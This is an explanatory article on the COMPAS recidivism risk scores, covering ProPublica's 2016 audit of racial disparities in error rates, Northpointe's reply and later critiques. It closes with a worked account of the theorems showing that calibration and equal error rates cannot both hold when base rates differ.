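# COMPAS recidivism scores and the dispute over error rates across groups

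## The COMPAS scores and how prediction errors are counted

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial questionnaire and scoring program made by Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. American criminal justice agencies have used it to estimate how likely a person is to be arrested again and what treatment or support that person might need. In 2016, *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica, reported that in Broward County, Florida, the scores had wrongly marked Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe replied that a given score meant much the same for both groups, and researchers have argued since about which of the two comparisons matters.

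### Built for supervision, used before trial

Tim Brennan, who taught statistics at the University of Colorado, and Dave Wells, who headed a corrections programme in Traverse City, Michigan, founded Northpointe in 1989. Brennan told ProPublica that he had found weaknesses in the Level of Service Inventory, a leading Canadian risk assessment, and wanted a tool that covered the major theories of why people commit crime. The first version of COMPAS dates from 1998. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) describes COMPAS as a tool to inform decisions about the placement, supervision and case management of offenders. In one example from the guide, probation staff score everyone in their caseload on recidivism and violence, then run the full assessment only on people who score moderate or high.

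Brennan did not originally plan for COMPAS to be used in sentencing. He testified in a Wisconsin case that he had "wanted to stay away from the courts" but gradually softened his position. He and Wells sold the company to Constellation Software, a Toronto conglomerate, in 2011.

A court-appointed monitor had overseen Broward County's jails since 1994, and in 2008 the sheriff's office decided to try risk scores instead of building another jail. Staff then began scoring nearly everyone soon after booking, except people on capital charges, and gave the results to the judges who decide on pretrial release. The county did not use the scores at sentencing. The sheriff's office paid for Florida State University's *Broward County Jail Forecast, Risk Assessment Evaluation, and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a 2009–2010 project that included an evaluation of COMPAS in this pretrial role.

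COMPAS was only loosely suited to pretrial release decisions. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* suggests that a pretrial agency might use only the scales for failure to appear in court, with probation using the recidivism and violence scales later. Northpointe also had a scale made for the release decision, which Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) traces to a sample of 2,831 felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) reports that each pretrial defendant in Broward received at least three scores, for recidivism, violence and failure to appear. Most of the later dispute concerns the general recidivism scale, which looks two years ahead, whereas a judge deciding on release is concerned with the time until the case ends. However, the company's own *Practitioner's Guide to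 COMPAS Core* (equivant, 2019) lists pretrial work among the uses its software modules support.

Broward has very probably stopped using COMPAS. Lipton (2020) asked the sheriff's office for its records on the tool in a public-records request, *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*, filed in January 2020. In an undated reply, sent after two reminders, the office said that the program "has not been used in over one year". It added that the vendor had hosted the system, so the office no longer had access to its own data. Later documents are consistent with this but do not prove it. OPPAGA's *County Pretrial Release Programs* (2025), an annual review by the Florida legislature's research office, counts ten risk tools that the state's pretrial programmes used in 2024 and names nine of them. COMPAS is not among the nine, though the review does not match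 tools to counties. The Broward Sheriff's Office's *BSO's Department of Community Programs* (2026) describes the county's pretrial supervision as of April 2026 and mentions no risk tool.

Public documents indicate that other places have adopted COMPAS. New York State had extended it to its probation departments outside New York City by 2010, and Wisconsin's corrections department launched it statewide in 2012. Michigan had a *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017) for staff who write presentence reports. Any of the three may have changed tools since, so these documents don't establish whether they still use COMPAS in 2026.

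### What goes into the recidivism score

The full questionnaire has 137 questions. Defendants answer some of them, and staff fill in others from criminal records. Race is not one of the questions. ProPublica described the product as a set of scores derived from the 137, which is fair as a description of the whole set, but many later accounts have taken it to mean that all 137 answers feed the recidivism score. They do not. The company gives these inputs for the general recidivism scale:

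- criminal involvement
- drug problems
- age at assessment
- age at first adjudication, meaning the first time a court ruled on a charge against the person
- number of prior arrests
- arrest rate
- vocation and education

Five of the seven are measures of age or criminal record. The list includes no attitude scales, so it leaves out the questionnaire's more notorious items, such as whether a hungry person has a right to steal.

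The company has not always given the same number of inputs. After a January 2018 article in *Science Advances* referred to 137 inputs, equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected that the great majority of the questions concern needs and that the risk assessment has "six inputs only". It did not name the six, so the difference from the list of seven is unexplained. The 2012 guide's figure of 25 items is easier to reconcile because some inputs are short scales, with four items under criminal involvement and eleven under vocation and education. By any of the company's counts, most of the questionnaire is not used in the score.

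The guide describes the recidivism scale as a linear equation, so the program multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Northpointe treats the weights as proprietary, so outsiders have tried to reconstruct them from published data.

### Deciles and bands

The equation produces a raw score, which in Northpointe's reference data runs from −2.84 to 1.87. Judges and probation officers normally see a decile score from 1 to 10 instead. Northpointe set the deciles by ranking the raw scores of a norm group, a reference sample of people already in the criminal justice system, and dividing the ranking into ten roughly equal parts. In the composite norm group of 7,381 people, decile 7 covers raw scores above 0.0 and up to 0.2, and decile 8 covers scores above 0.2 and up to 0.4.

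A decile score ranks a person against a norm group. A 7 means that about 60% of the norm group scored lower and about 30% scored higher, not that the person has a 70% chance of recidivism. The guide lists eight norm groups (prison and parole, jail, probation, and a composite, each for men and for women), and each agency chooses which to use. Northpointe cautions that a low decile does not necessarily indicate low risk if the norm group consists of unusually high-risk people.

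The deciles work as designed when the norm group suits the population being scored. New York State's Division of Criminal Justice Services checked 16,303 probation cases from 2009 and found that about a tenth of them received each score and that the rearrest rate rose with each decile. The study did not compare racial groups.

The program also sorts the recidivism deciles into three bands: Low for 1–4, Medium for 5–7 and High for 8–10. (A copy of ProPublica's method page from May 2016 gives Low as 1–3 and Medium as 4–7, which does not match the guide.)

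### Counting errors in a group of 100

To count errors, an analyst must first turn the ten-step score into a yes-or-no prediction by choosing a threshold above which a person counts as higher risk. Larson and colleagues counted everyone above the Low band because, according to Northpointe's guide, medium and high scores attract more interest from supervision agencies than low ones. The analyst must also choose an outcome to check the predictions against. For most of their analysis, Larson and colleagues defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years. An arrest is only a stand-in for an offence, so a person who commits a burglary and is never arrested for it counts as a non-recidivist.

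In an invented group of 100 defendants, 40 recidivate over two years, so the base rate is 40%. With the threshold set just above the Low band, 45 people count as higher risk, or "flagged", and 27 of them recidivate. By subtraction, the other 18 flagged people do not recidivate, and of the 55 people who are not flagged, 13 recidivate and 42 do not.

| | Recidivate | Do not recidivate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
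| Flagged (5–10) | 27 | 18 | 45 |
| Not flagged (1–4) | 13 | 42 | 55 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of non-recidivists whom the score flags (18 of 60, or 30%). The false negative rate is the share of recidivists whom it rates low (13 of 40, or 32.5%). The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who recidivate (27 of 45, or 60%).

The same 18 people, who were flagged but did not reoffend, appear in two of these figures. They make up 30% of the 60 non-recidivists (the false positive rate) and 40% of the 45 people flagged (one minus the positive predictive value). Both percentages can be loosely described as "how often the score wrongly flags someone", and much confusion about COMPAS comes from switching between them. A judge looking at a flagged defendant cannot know whether that person will reoffend, so the positive predictive value is the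 figure that bears on how far to trust the flag. A defendant who would not have reoffended has reason to care about the false positive rate.

All three figures depend on the threshold. Suppose the 100 people spread over the scores like this:

| Decile score | People | Recidivate | Do not recidivate | Share who recidivate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 30 | 5 | 25 | 17% |
| 3–4 | 25 | 8 | 17 | 32% |
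| 5–7 | 25 | 13 | 12 | 52% |
| 8–10 | 20 | 14 | 6 | 70% |

If the analyst flags only the High band, 20 people remain flagged, 6 of them wrongly, and the false positive rate drops from 30% to 10%. But 26 of the 40 recidivists go unflagged, so the false negative rate doubles to 65%. If the analyst instead flags everyone who scores 3 or higher, the false negative rate falls to 12.5% and the false positive rate rises to 58%. The positive predictive value is 70% at the stricter threshold and 50% at the looser one. For a given set of scores, changing the threshold to reduce one kind of error either increases the other or leaves it unchanged.

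The AUC, or area under the curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen recidivist has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-recidivist, with ties counting as half. The invented group contains 40 × 60 = 2,400 such pairs. Using the four score ranges in the table, the recidivist scores higher in 1,502 pairs and the two tie in 501, so the AUC is (1,502 + 250.5) / 2,400, or about 0.73. Ranking people at random would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

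Northpointe's guide treats 0.65 to 0.69 as modest to moderate accuracy and 0.70 to 0.75 as moderate to strong. The seven studies it lists cover the two main risk scales and several outcomes, with values from 0.65 to 0.74. For Broward, Larson and colleagues report concordance, a related statistic that also accounts for how soon people recidivate. It is 63.6% with the three bands and 66.4% with the ten deciles. The lower figure for the bands makes sense, since they discard the ordering within each band.

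Two groups can have the same AUC but very different false positive rates, because AUC depends only on how scores rank people within a group. If every raw score in a group rose by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but more people might cross the threshold.

Suppose the 100 defendants consist of two groups, A and B. Error rate balance, also called equalized odds, holds if both groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Given the totals above, these rates would be 30% and 32.5% in each group. Predictive parity holds if both groups have the same positive predictive value, so that 60% of the flagged people in each group recidivate.

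Calibration across groups means that, at each score, the same share of people recidivates in A as in B. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. If A's flagged members were mostly in the High band, where 70% recidivate, and B's were mostly in the Medium band, where 52% do, the flag would be right more often in A even though each score corresponded to the same recidivism rate in both groups.

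Groups A and B can be defined by traits other than race. A subgroup is any set of people who share one or more recorded traits, and its error rates become less reliable as it gets smaller. If 8 of the 100 people are women under 25 and 6 of them do not recidivate, one mistaken flag gives that subgroup a false positive rate of 17%, and two give it a rate of 33%.

The tables also assume that the records cover all 100 people for the full two years. Real records often end sooner because the study closes or the person moves away, which statisticians call censoring. Suppose the file on one of the 42 unflagged non-recidivists ends after 14 months, and police arrest that person in month 20. The correct count is then 41 recidivists, 14 of them missed, and the false negative rate is 34.1% instead of 32.5%. One such case makes little difference, but many can distort a comparison between groups, especially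 if records end early more often in one group.

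## ProPublica's audit and the first replies

Before 2016, evaluators of COMPAS had paid little attention to whether its errors differed by race. ProPublica describes two earlier studies that compared racial groups. Northpointe's own study of 2,328 people, published in 2009, found that the recidivism score was 67% accurate for Black men and 69% accurate for white men. The Florida State researchers called its accuracy in Broward "equivalent" across races. Neither study checked whether one group was mistakenly rated high risk more often.

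Larson and colleagues borrowed a simple method from Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army, who in 2006 cross-tabulated risk ratings and outcomes for 532 men in a work-release programme. He found that the tool used to rate them, a version of the Level of Service Inventory, had wrongly classed 42.7% of the African American men as high risk, compared with 27.7% of the white men.

### Building the sample

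Larson and colleagues used a public-records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They dropped anyone scored at parole, probation or another later stage, because the county mainly used the scores for pretrial release. That left 11,757 people. They then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, dated up to 1 April 2016, from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. They used jail and prison records to determine when each person had been in custody, and the sheriff's office's classifications for race.

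Matching by name produces errors when someone has mistyped a name or birth date. Larson and colleagues found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points. That rate is too low to explain the gaps they went on to report.

ProPublica took its definition of recidivism from Northpointe's 2009 study, which had counted fingerprintable arrests that led to a charge and a filing. ProPublica took this to mean an offence that led to a jail booking and was committed after the one for which the person was scored. It left out traffic tickets, some breaches of municipal ordinances, arrests for missing a court date, and late charges for older crimes. It counted misdemeanours, even driving with an expired licence.

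To calculate the error rates, ProPublica removed people with less than two years of follow-up, which left 7,214 people. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found that this sample contained too many recidivists. A Medium or High rating counted as a flag, as in the invented example of 100 defendants.

### The counts by race

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low, did not recidivate | 990 | 1,139 |
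| Medium or High, did not recidivate | 805 | 349 |
| Low, recidivated | 532 | 461 |
| Medium or High, recidivated | 1,369 | 505 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

Among people who did not recidivate, COMPAS had flagged 805 of 1,795 Black defendants and 349 of 1,488 white defendants. These are false positive rates of 44.9% and 23.5%, the source of the "almost twice" in ProPublica's article. The false negative rate, the share of recidivists who had Low ratings, was higher for white defendants (47.7%) than for Black defendants (28.0%). The positive predictive value was similar, at 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

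ProPublica also wrote that COMPAS "correctly predicts recidivism 61 percent of the time". This is the positive predictive value for the whole sample. Across all ratings, including Low ones, 65% were right. The first version of the methods article contained a similar error. Larson and colleagues gave 59% and 63% as the rates at which the algorithm "made mistakes" for white and Black defendants, but these were the rates at which its flags were right. The current text describes them correctly.

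### Where "45 percent more likely" comes from

Black defendants might have scored higher because they were younger or had longer records. To allow for this, Larson and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which models the odds of an outcome from several factors at once. The outcome was a rating above Low, and the factors were race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, whether the current charge was a felony or a misdemeanour, and whether the person went on to recidivate within two years. Because the model used details of the current case, it left out people for whom the reporters could not find one dated within 30 days of the scoring. It covered 6,172 people.

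The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477. Raising *e* to that power gives an odds ratio of about 1.61, so the odds of a higher rating were 1.61 times those of a white defendant with the same values on the other factors. Odds are not probabilities, however, and "61% more likely" would have been wrong. D-Lab's *Chapter 2 Bias in the Data (Risk of Recidivism Analysis)*, a notebook that reruns the regression, shows the conversion to a ratio of probabilities:

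risk ratio = odds ratio / (1 − p₀ + p₀ × odds ratio)

Here p₀ is the chance of a higher rating in the model's baseline group: white men aged 25 to 45, charged with a felony, with no prior offences and no recidivism in the next two years. That chance is 17.9% in the model, so the formula gives 1.61 / (0.821 + 0.288), or 1.45. A Black man with the same profile had a 25.9% chance of a higher rating.

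The 45% therefore describes one kind of defendant, but ProPublica presented it as a figure for Black defendants in general. The published coefficients give a smaller ratio for people who were likely to get a higher rating anyway. Among men of the same age and charge who had five prior offences and did recidivate, the chance of a higher rating is about 62% for white men and 73% for Black men, which makes Black men about 17% more likely to get one.

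The regression also leaves out COMPAS inputs such as drug problems, education, work and age at first adjudication. If these differ by race, the coefficient for race includes their effect. The regression is good evidence that Black defendants scored higher than white defendants who were similar on the factors it includes. Race is not an input to COMPAS, so this result is not evidence that COMPAS would score two identical questionnaires differently.

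### The Cox model and the violence score

Some defendants in the data had less than two years at liberty, so Larson and colleagues also used a Cox model, which compares how quickly people in different groups recidivate and can include people with shorter follow-up. They applied it to 10,314 defendants, counting each as at risk from the day of scoring until a new offence or 1 April 2016, minus any time in custody. People in the High band recidivated at 3.5 times the rate of people in the Low band, compared with 5.6 times in Northpointe's 2009 study. The model's concordance was 63.6% overall, 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3% for Black defendants. Women in the High band recidivated less often than men in the High band.

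Larson and colleagues then let the effect of each band vary by race. High-band white defendants recidivated at 3.61 times the rate of Low-band white defendants. For Black defendants the ratio was 2.99, and the reporters concluded that the score performed differently for the two groups. But the ratio is smaller mainly because Low-band Black defendants recidivated at about 1.32 times the rate of Low-band white defendants. High-band Black defendants recidivated at about 3.95 times that same rate (1.32 × 2.99), slightly faster than High-band white defendants.

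For violent crime, ProPublica called the score "remarkably unreliable" because only 20% of the people it flagged (389 of 1,986) went on to commit a violent offence. A low positive predictive value is hard to avoid when the outcome is rare, and only 11% of the whole sample had a new violent offence on record. The flagged group's rate was still about two and a half times the 8% rate among people rated Low. But a judge who reads a Medium or High violence score as a forecast of violence will usually be wrong. The racial gap in false positives was also slightly wider in relative terms than for the general recidivism score, at 38.1% for Black defendants and 18.5% for white defendants.

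### Northpointe's reply and the defendant's side

William Dieterich and colleagues at Northpointe published a 37-page reply, *COMPAS Risk Scales*, in July 2016. They worked from the same data and objected mainly to the choice of statistic. Hamilton (2019), in *Debating Algorithmic Fairness*, describes the dispute in these terms, with ProPublica relying on the false positive rate and Northpointe on the positive predictive value. Northpointe called ProPublica's rates "model errors" and argued that it should have counted "target population errors", meaning errors among people who received a given rating. The two ways of counting use the same numerators:

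| Error | Counted among | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, did not recidivate | All non-recidivists | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Flagged, did not recidivate | Everyone flagged | 37% | 41% |
| Rated Low, recidivated | All recidivists | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Rated Low, recidivated | Everyone rated Low | 35% | 29% |

By Northpointe's count, a flag was wrong slightly more often for white defendants, and a Low rating was wrong slightly more often for Black defendants. If this is a bias, it is small and favours Black defendants. ProPublica's and Northpointe's figures can both be right because the recidivism rates differ, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

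Northpointe also reported an AUC of 0.69 for both groups. In a technical response, ProPublica objected to the ROC curves Northpointe had drawn to illustrate this. An ROC curve plots the share of recidivists flagged against the share of non-recidivists flagged at every threshold, and the AUC is the area under it. Decile scores take only whole values, but Northpointe had smoothed the curves, which hid some differences between the groups. The objection is fair but doesn't matter much, since groups with equal AUCs can have very different false positive rates.

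In a separate reply for general readers, ProPublica accepted that one would expect more Black defendants to be classified as higher risk, given their higher rate of rearrest, but called this "not the whole story". Its main argument was that the tool looks very different to defendants, particularly those wrongly flagged, than to the judges who use it. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and still be biased from the defendant's.

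ProPublica's supporting arguments are weaker. It noted that COMPAS flagged 59% of Black defendants, while 51% recidivated, and 35% of white defendants, while 39% recidivated. It inferred that the tool overestimated the risk of Black defendants and underestimated that of white defendants. This inference depends on the score threshold for a flag. If only the High band counts, COMPAS flags about 27% of Black defendants and 11% of white defendants in the regression sample, well below each group's recidivism rate.

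ProPublica also used likelihood ratios to argue that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to recidivate than Black defendants with higher scores, but the opposite was true in its own data. A likelihood ratio is the factor by which a higher score multiplies the odds of recidivism. It was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, but their odds before accounting for the score were 0.65 and 1.06. Multiplying gives odds of about 1.45 for white defendants with higher scores and 1.70 for Black defendants with higher scores, or recidivism rates of 59% and 63%.

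The general reply confused the two denominators when it stated that 45% of "black, higher risk defendants were misclassified". The correct figure for that group is 37%, since 45% is the misclassification rate among Black defendants who did not recidivate.

### A test for predictive bias

In September 2016, the criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp joined the argument with *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, which applied a method that psychologists use to check educational and employment tests for bias. They wrote that they were not advocating for COMPAS or endorsing risk scores at sentencing. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* nonetheless cites the article in the company's defence.

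The test checks whether a given score corresponds to the same rate of rearrest in each group. It plots the chance of rearrest against the decile score, with separate lines for Black and white defendants. If the slopes differ, the score separates risky from less risky people better in one group. If the slopes match but the intercepts differ, one line lies above the other, so the same score corresponds to a higher rate of rearrest in one group. If both match, the test shows no predictive bias.

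Flores and colleagues kept only the 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's regression sample and fitted four logistic models of rearrest within two years. All four included age and sex.

| Model | Added to age and sex | Odds ratio for Black defendants | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Race | 1.45 | 297.68 |
| 2 | Decile score | – | 804.42 |
| 3 | Decile score and race | 1.09 | 806.13 |
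| 4 | Decile score, race and their interaction | 1.12 | 806.19 |

The chi-square figure measures how much a model improves on one with no predictors. Adding the decile score raises this figure greatly. Adding race then raises it by only 1.71, below the usual significance cut-off of 3.84 for one extra term, so the intercepts for Black and white defendants do not differ significantly. Adding the interaction between race and score, which tests whether the slopes differ, raises it by only 0.06. The AUC was 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants, and this difference was not significant either.

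Within each broad band, Black defendants recidivated more often than white defendants. The rates were 35% against 29% in the Low band, 56% against 53% in Medium and 75% against 73% in High. Part of the Low-band gap arises because the band covers several scores, and white defendants in it were more likely to have the lowest one. Responsibly's *Demo*, a recalculation published with a software toolkit for checking fairness, gives the number of people at each decile. Of the white defendants in the Low band, 43% had a score of 1, compared with 27% of the Black defendants.

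For general recidivism, the test supports Northpointe's claim that a score means much the same for both groups. The evidence on violent crime is less clear. Flores and colleagues report no significant effect of race there either, but in their table adding race raises the chi-square from 345.34 to 350.49. That increase of 5.15 is significant at the usual 5% level, but not at the stricter 0.1% level they recommend for large samples. At the same violence score, Black defendants had about 24% higher odds of a violent arrest than white defendants. In the High band, 47% of Black defendants had such an arrest, compared with 38% of white defendants. (Flores and colleagues count 3,967 Black and white defendants, whereas ProPublica's violence regression had 3,377, and they do not explain the difference.) If the gap in arrest rates is real, the violence score understates Black defendants' rate of rearrest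 relative to white defendants', which is the opposite of what ProPublica's headline suggests.

### Five criticisms of the audit

Flores and colleagues also made five criticisms of ProPublica's work. Julia Angwin, one of the reporters, responded in notes on a copy of their paper, which H2O's online casebook *Ethics and Governance of AI (Fall 2019)* (2019) lists among its readings. Several of the criticisms overlap with Northpointe's, and ProPublica addressed those in its technical response.

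Flores and colleagues objected that Northpointe had developed the recidivism scales for people under supervision after their cases had ended, while ProPublica tested them on people awaiting trial. They also objected that ProPublica had excluded arrests for failure to appear, a standard pretrial outcome. ProPublica answered that Broward County used the scores mainly for pretrial release decisions. Flores and colleagues are right about the scales' design. But an audit of a tool in use has to cover the people it is used on, and the mismatch counts against the county at least as much as against the reporters.

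COMPAS sorts scores into three bands, Low, Medium and High, and Flores and colleagues said that ProPublica was wrong to reduce them to a yes-or-no prediction. They recommended running the comparison twice, once with Medium grouped with High and once with Medium grouped with Low. Northpointe had likewise complained that flagging Medium scores inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica defended its threshold by citing Northpointe's guide, and said that the disparity was "starker" when only High scores were flagged.

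Flores and colleagues found a disparity in false positive rates whether or not they counted Medium scores as a flag. With Medium and High both counted, the rates were 42% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants. With High alone, they were 14% and 5%, close to the 16% and 5% that ProPublica found in its larger sample. The stricter threshold lowers both rates, as Northpointe said, and roughly halves the gap in percentage points, but it raises the ratio between the rates from about two to about three.

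Flores and colleagues objected to treating higher average scores as bias, because a group with a higher rate of rearrest should have higher average scores if the tool works. They and Northpointe also objected that ProPublica's regression was backwards, because it used later recidivism to predict an earlier score. ProPublica replied that it was not trying to forecast recidivism, but to test whether race was still related to the score after adjusting for other factors, including recidivism. That is a legitimate question, even though the score came before the outcome. The false positive rate also starts from the outcome and looks back at the score, so this disagreement is part of the wider one over which measure to use.

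Flores and colleagues faulted ProPublica for not using or mentioning the standards for testing bias published by American educational and psychological associations. Their slope-and-intercept test follows those standards, but it doesn't measure false positives, so it cannot refute ProPublica's finding about them. For the same 5,278 defendants, COMPAS scores pass the test for general recidivism but have false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants.

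Flores and colleagues said ProPublica overstated its results from the Cox model, in which the interactions between race and score had p-values of 0.0574 and 0.0578. Both are above the conventional significance threshold of 0.05, and they argued for a much stricter threshold because the sample had more than 10,000 people. They are right that ProPublica should not have drawn a firm conclusion from these figures, but the criticism does not apply to the main finding. The gap of 21 points in false positive rates, with about 1,500 or more people in each group, is around 13 times its standard error.

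Northpointe raised some smaller points about the data as well. It found that some periods at risk overlapped in the file for the survival analysis, where each person's periods should follow one another. ProPublica conceded this error, which affected four of 10,985 defendants in the violence data, and said that excluding them would not change the results. Northpointe also suggested that different defendants' deciles might have been set against different norm groups. ProPublica said it had used the labels that the program assigned. That is true, but the program could still have used different norm groups to assign them.

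### An undefined word and a single county

Most of the dispute was about what "bias" meant. In August 2016 Abe Gong, posting on the code-sharing site GitHub as abegong (2016), asked Jeff Larson whether ProPublica was claiming that COMPAS was statistically biased or unfair in some other sense. Larson referred him to the published articles, and Gong replied that he had read them all more than once and that they never defined "bias". Before this, Larson had pointed out that Gong's own analysis paired the violence score with general recidivism, and Gong had corrected it.

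More data from Broward could not have settled that question, but data from elsewhere could have shown how far the result generalises. The size of the gap depends on which norm group an agency picks, whom it scores, and how often police arrest people in each group, all of which vary from place to place. Broward scored nearly everyone booked into jail, while New York used COMPAS on people already on probation. Still, one county is enough to refute the idea that a score with similar predictive values for two groups must also have similar error rates for them.

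ProPublica also could not establish how many of the 805 wrongly flagged Black defendants spent longer in jail because of their scores. It found only a slight correlation between higher scores and longer pretrial detention, and noted that people with high scores might simply be poorer and less able to pay bond. John Hurley, the judge who ran most of Broward's pretrial release hearings, told the reporters that he had not relied on COMPAS "in a couple years".

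## Proofs that the fairness criteria conflict

Northpointe's reply left open whether a better score could have met both the company's standard of fairness and ProPublica's. Within months, two papers proved that no realistic predictor can meet both standards exactly when two groups have different base rates. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved this for scores that estimate a probability, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proved it for yes-or-no flags.

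The conflict is older than COMPAS. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) reports that researchers working on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of fairness and showed that these definitions cannot all hold at once.

### An equation linking the four rates

Chouldechova's result needs only the four cells of the error table. Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains pN recidivists, and the score flags a share 1 − FNR of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. That makes pN × (1 − FNR) correct flags. If PPV is the positive predictive value, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)N non-recidivists gives the false positive rate (FPR):

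FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation only rearranges counts, so it holds for any yes-or-no prediction, including a judge's guess. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so the false positive rates must differ unless everyone flagged reoffends or no one flagged does.

For Black defendants in the Broward data, the three factors are 1.059, 0.588 and 0.720. Their product is 0.448, which is ProPublica's 44.9% apart from rounding. For white defendants, they are 0.649, 0.691 and 0.523, which gives 23.5%. The equation also shows what would happen to a group with the Black defendants' base rate if some of its other rates matched those of white defendants:

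| Group | Base rate | PPV | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 39.4% | 59.1% | 47.7% | 23.5% |
| Black defendants | 51.4% | 63.0% | 28.0% | 44.9% |
| Black base rate, white PPV and FNR | 51.4% | 59.1% | 47.7% | 38.3% |
| Black base rate, white FNR and FPR | 51.4% | 70.2% | 47.7% | 23.5% |
| Black base rate, white PPV and FPR | 51.4% | 59.1% | 68.0% | 23.5% |

If white defendants had the Black defendants' base rate but kept their own PPV and FNR, their false positive rate would rise from 23.5% to about 38%, which is 15 of the 21 points between the two groups. If Black defendants had the white base rate but kept their own PPV and FNR, their false positive rate would fall from 44.9% to 27.5%, a change of 17 points. Arithmetically, then, the difference in base rates accounts for most of the gap. The rest comes from the lower false negative rate among Black defendants, which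 their higher PPV partly offsets.

With equal error rates, the same COMPAS rating would have corresponded to different recidivism rates for Black and white defendants. If COMPAS had made errors among Black defendants at the same rates as among white defendants, it would have flagged about 994 Black defendants who recidivated and 421 who did not. Thus 70% of flagged Black defendants would have recidivated, compared with 59% of flagged white defendants. Among defendants rated low, 40% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants would have recidivated. A judge who knew this would have had a reason to interpret the same rating differently depending on the defendant's race.

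Chouldechova found that COMPAS approximately satisfies predictive parity when the flag covers scores above 4 or any higher cut-off, but fails error rate balance across the range of cut-offs. "Approximately" is fair because the two groups' predictive values differ by 3.8 points, which is about 1.9 times the standard error of the difference and just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

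### The theorem for probability scores

Kleinberg and colleagues set three conditions for a score between 0 and 1:

- Calibration within groups: among people in either group with a score of, say, 0.6, 60% recidivate.
- Balance for the negative class: non-recidivists have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: recidivists have the same average score in both groups.

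This form of calibration is stricter than calibration across groups because the score itself must equal the recidivism rate. An analyst therefore has to convert COMPAS deciles into probabilities before applying the theorem. The two balance conditions extend the requirements of equal false positive and false negative rates to scores that are not simply yes or no.

The theorem is that all three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The proof is short. Let x be the average score of a group's non-recidivists and y the average score of its recidivists. Calibration means that the scores at each level add up to the number of recidivists at that level. Over the whole group, the scores therefore add up to the total number of recidivists. Dividing by the size of the group gives

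(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

For a given base rate, this equation describes a straight line, which is x = 0.649(1 − y) for white defendants in Broward and x = 1.059(1 − y) for Black defendants. The balance conditions require both groups to have the same x and y, so the point (x, y) must be on both lines. The lines meet only at x = 0 and y = 1. Since no score can be below 0 or above 1, every non-recidivist must then have a score of 0 and every recidivist a score of 1.

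A score based on COMPAS ratings can be calibrated within each racial group and still average higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same outcome. Suppose an analyst turns ProPublica's flag into a calibrated score by giving each defendant the recidivism rate of defendants of the same race and flag status. Black defendants score 0.63 if flagged and 0.35 if rated Low, and white defendants score 0.59 and 0.29. The average score among recidivists is then 0.55 for Black defendants and 0.45 for white defendants, and among non-recidivists it is 0.48 and 0.36.

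The proof applies however the scores are computed, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that it covers human decision-makers as well as algorithms. Their model assumes that the scorer knows the true recidivism rate for every combination of recorded traits, so better analysis of the same traits cannot get around the theorem. New information that made prediction more accurate would bring both groups closer to the point where the lines meet.

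Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible but do not guarantee them, so *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) presents the result as an "only if". When base rates match, the two lines coincide, but the groups can still sit at different points on the line if the score predicts better for one of them. Giving everyone the base rate as a score would satisfy all three conditions but be useless. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a more informative solution doesn't always exist, and that a fair one may be less accurate than the best calibrated score. If people with identical traits must all receive the same score, even deciding whether an informative solution exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every such problem quickly.

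### How much near-equality helps

Few people would call a score unfair because two rates differed by a tenth of a point. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore proved an approximate version of the theorem. Suppose each of the three conditions holds to within a relative error ε. Then either the two base rates are within f(ε) of each other, or recidivists in both groups have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε), where

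f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

With a tolerance of 1%, f(ε) is 0.105. The Broward base rates differ by 0.121, so recidivists in both groups would need an average score of at least 0.895. With a tolerance of 5%, f(ε) rises to 0.318, so the Broward base rates count as approximately equal and the theorem imposes no limit. The theorem constrains scores in this county only up to a tolerance of about 1.2%.

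A direct calculation gives a stricter bound. If calibration is exact and the average scores may differ by 5%, the equations for the two lines still require white recidivists to have an average score of about 0.88. No score with an AUC near 0.7 gives them an average close to that.

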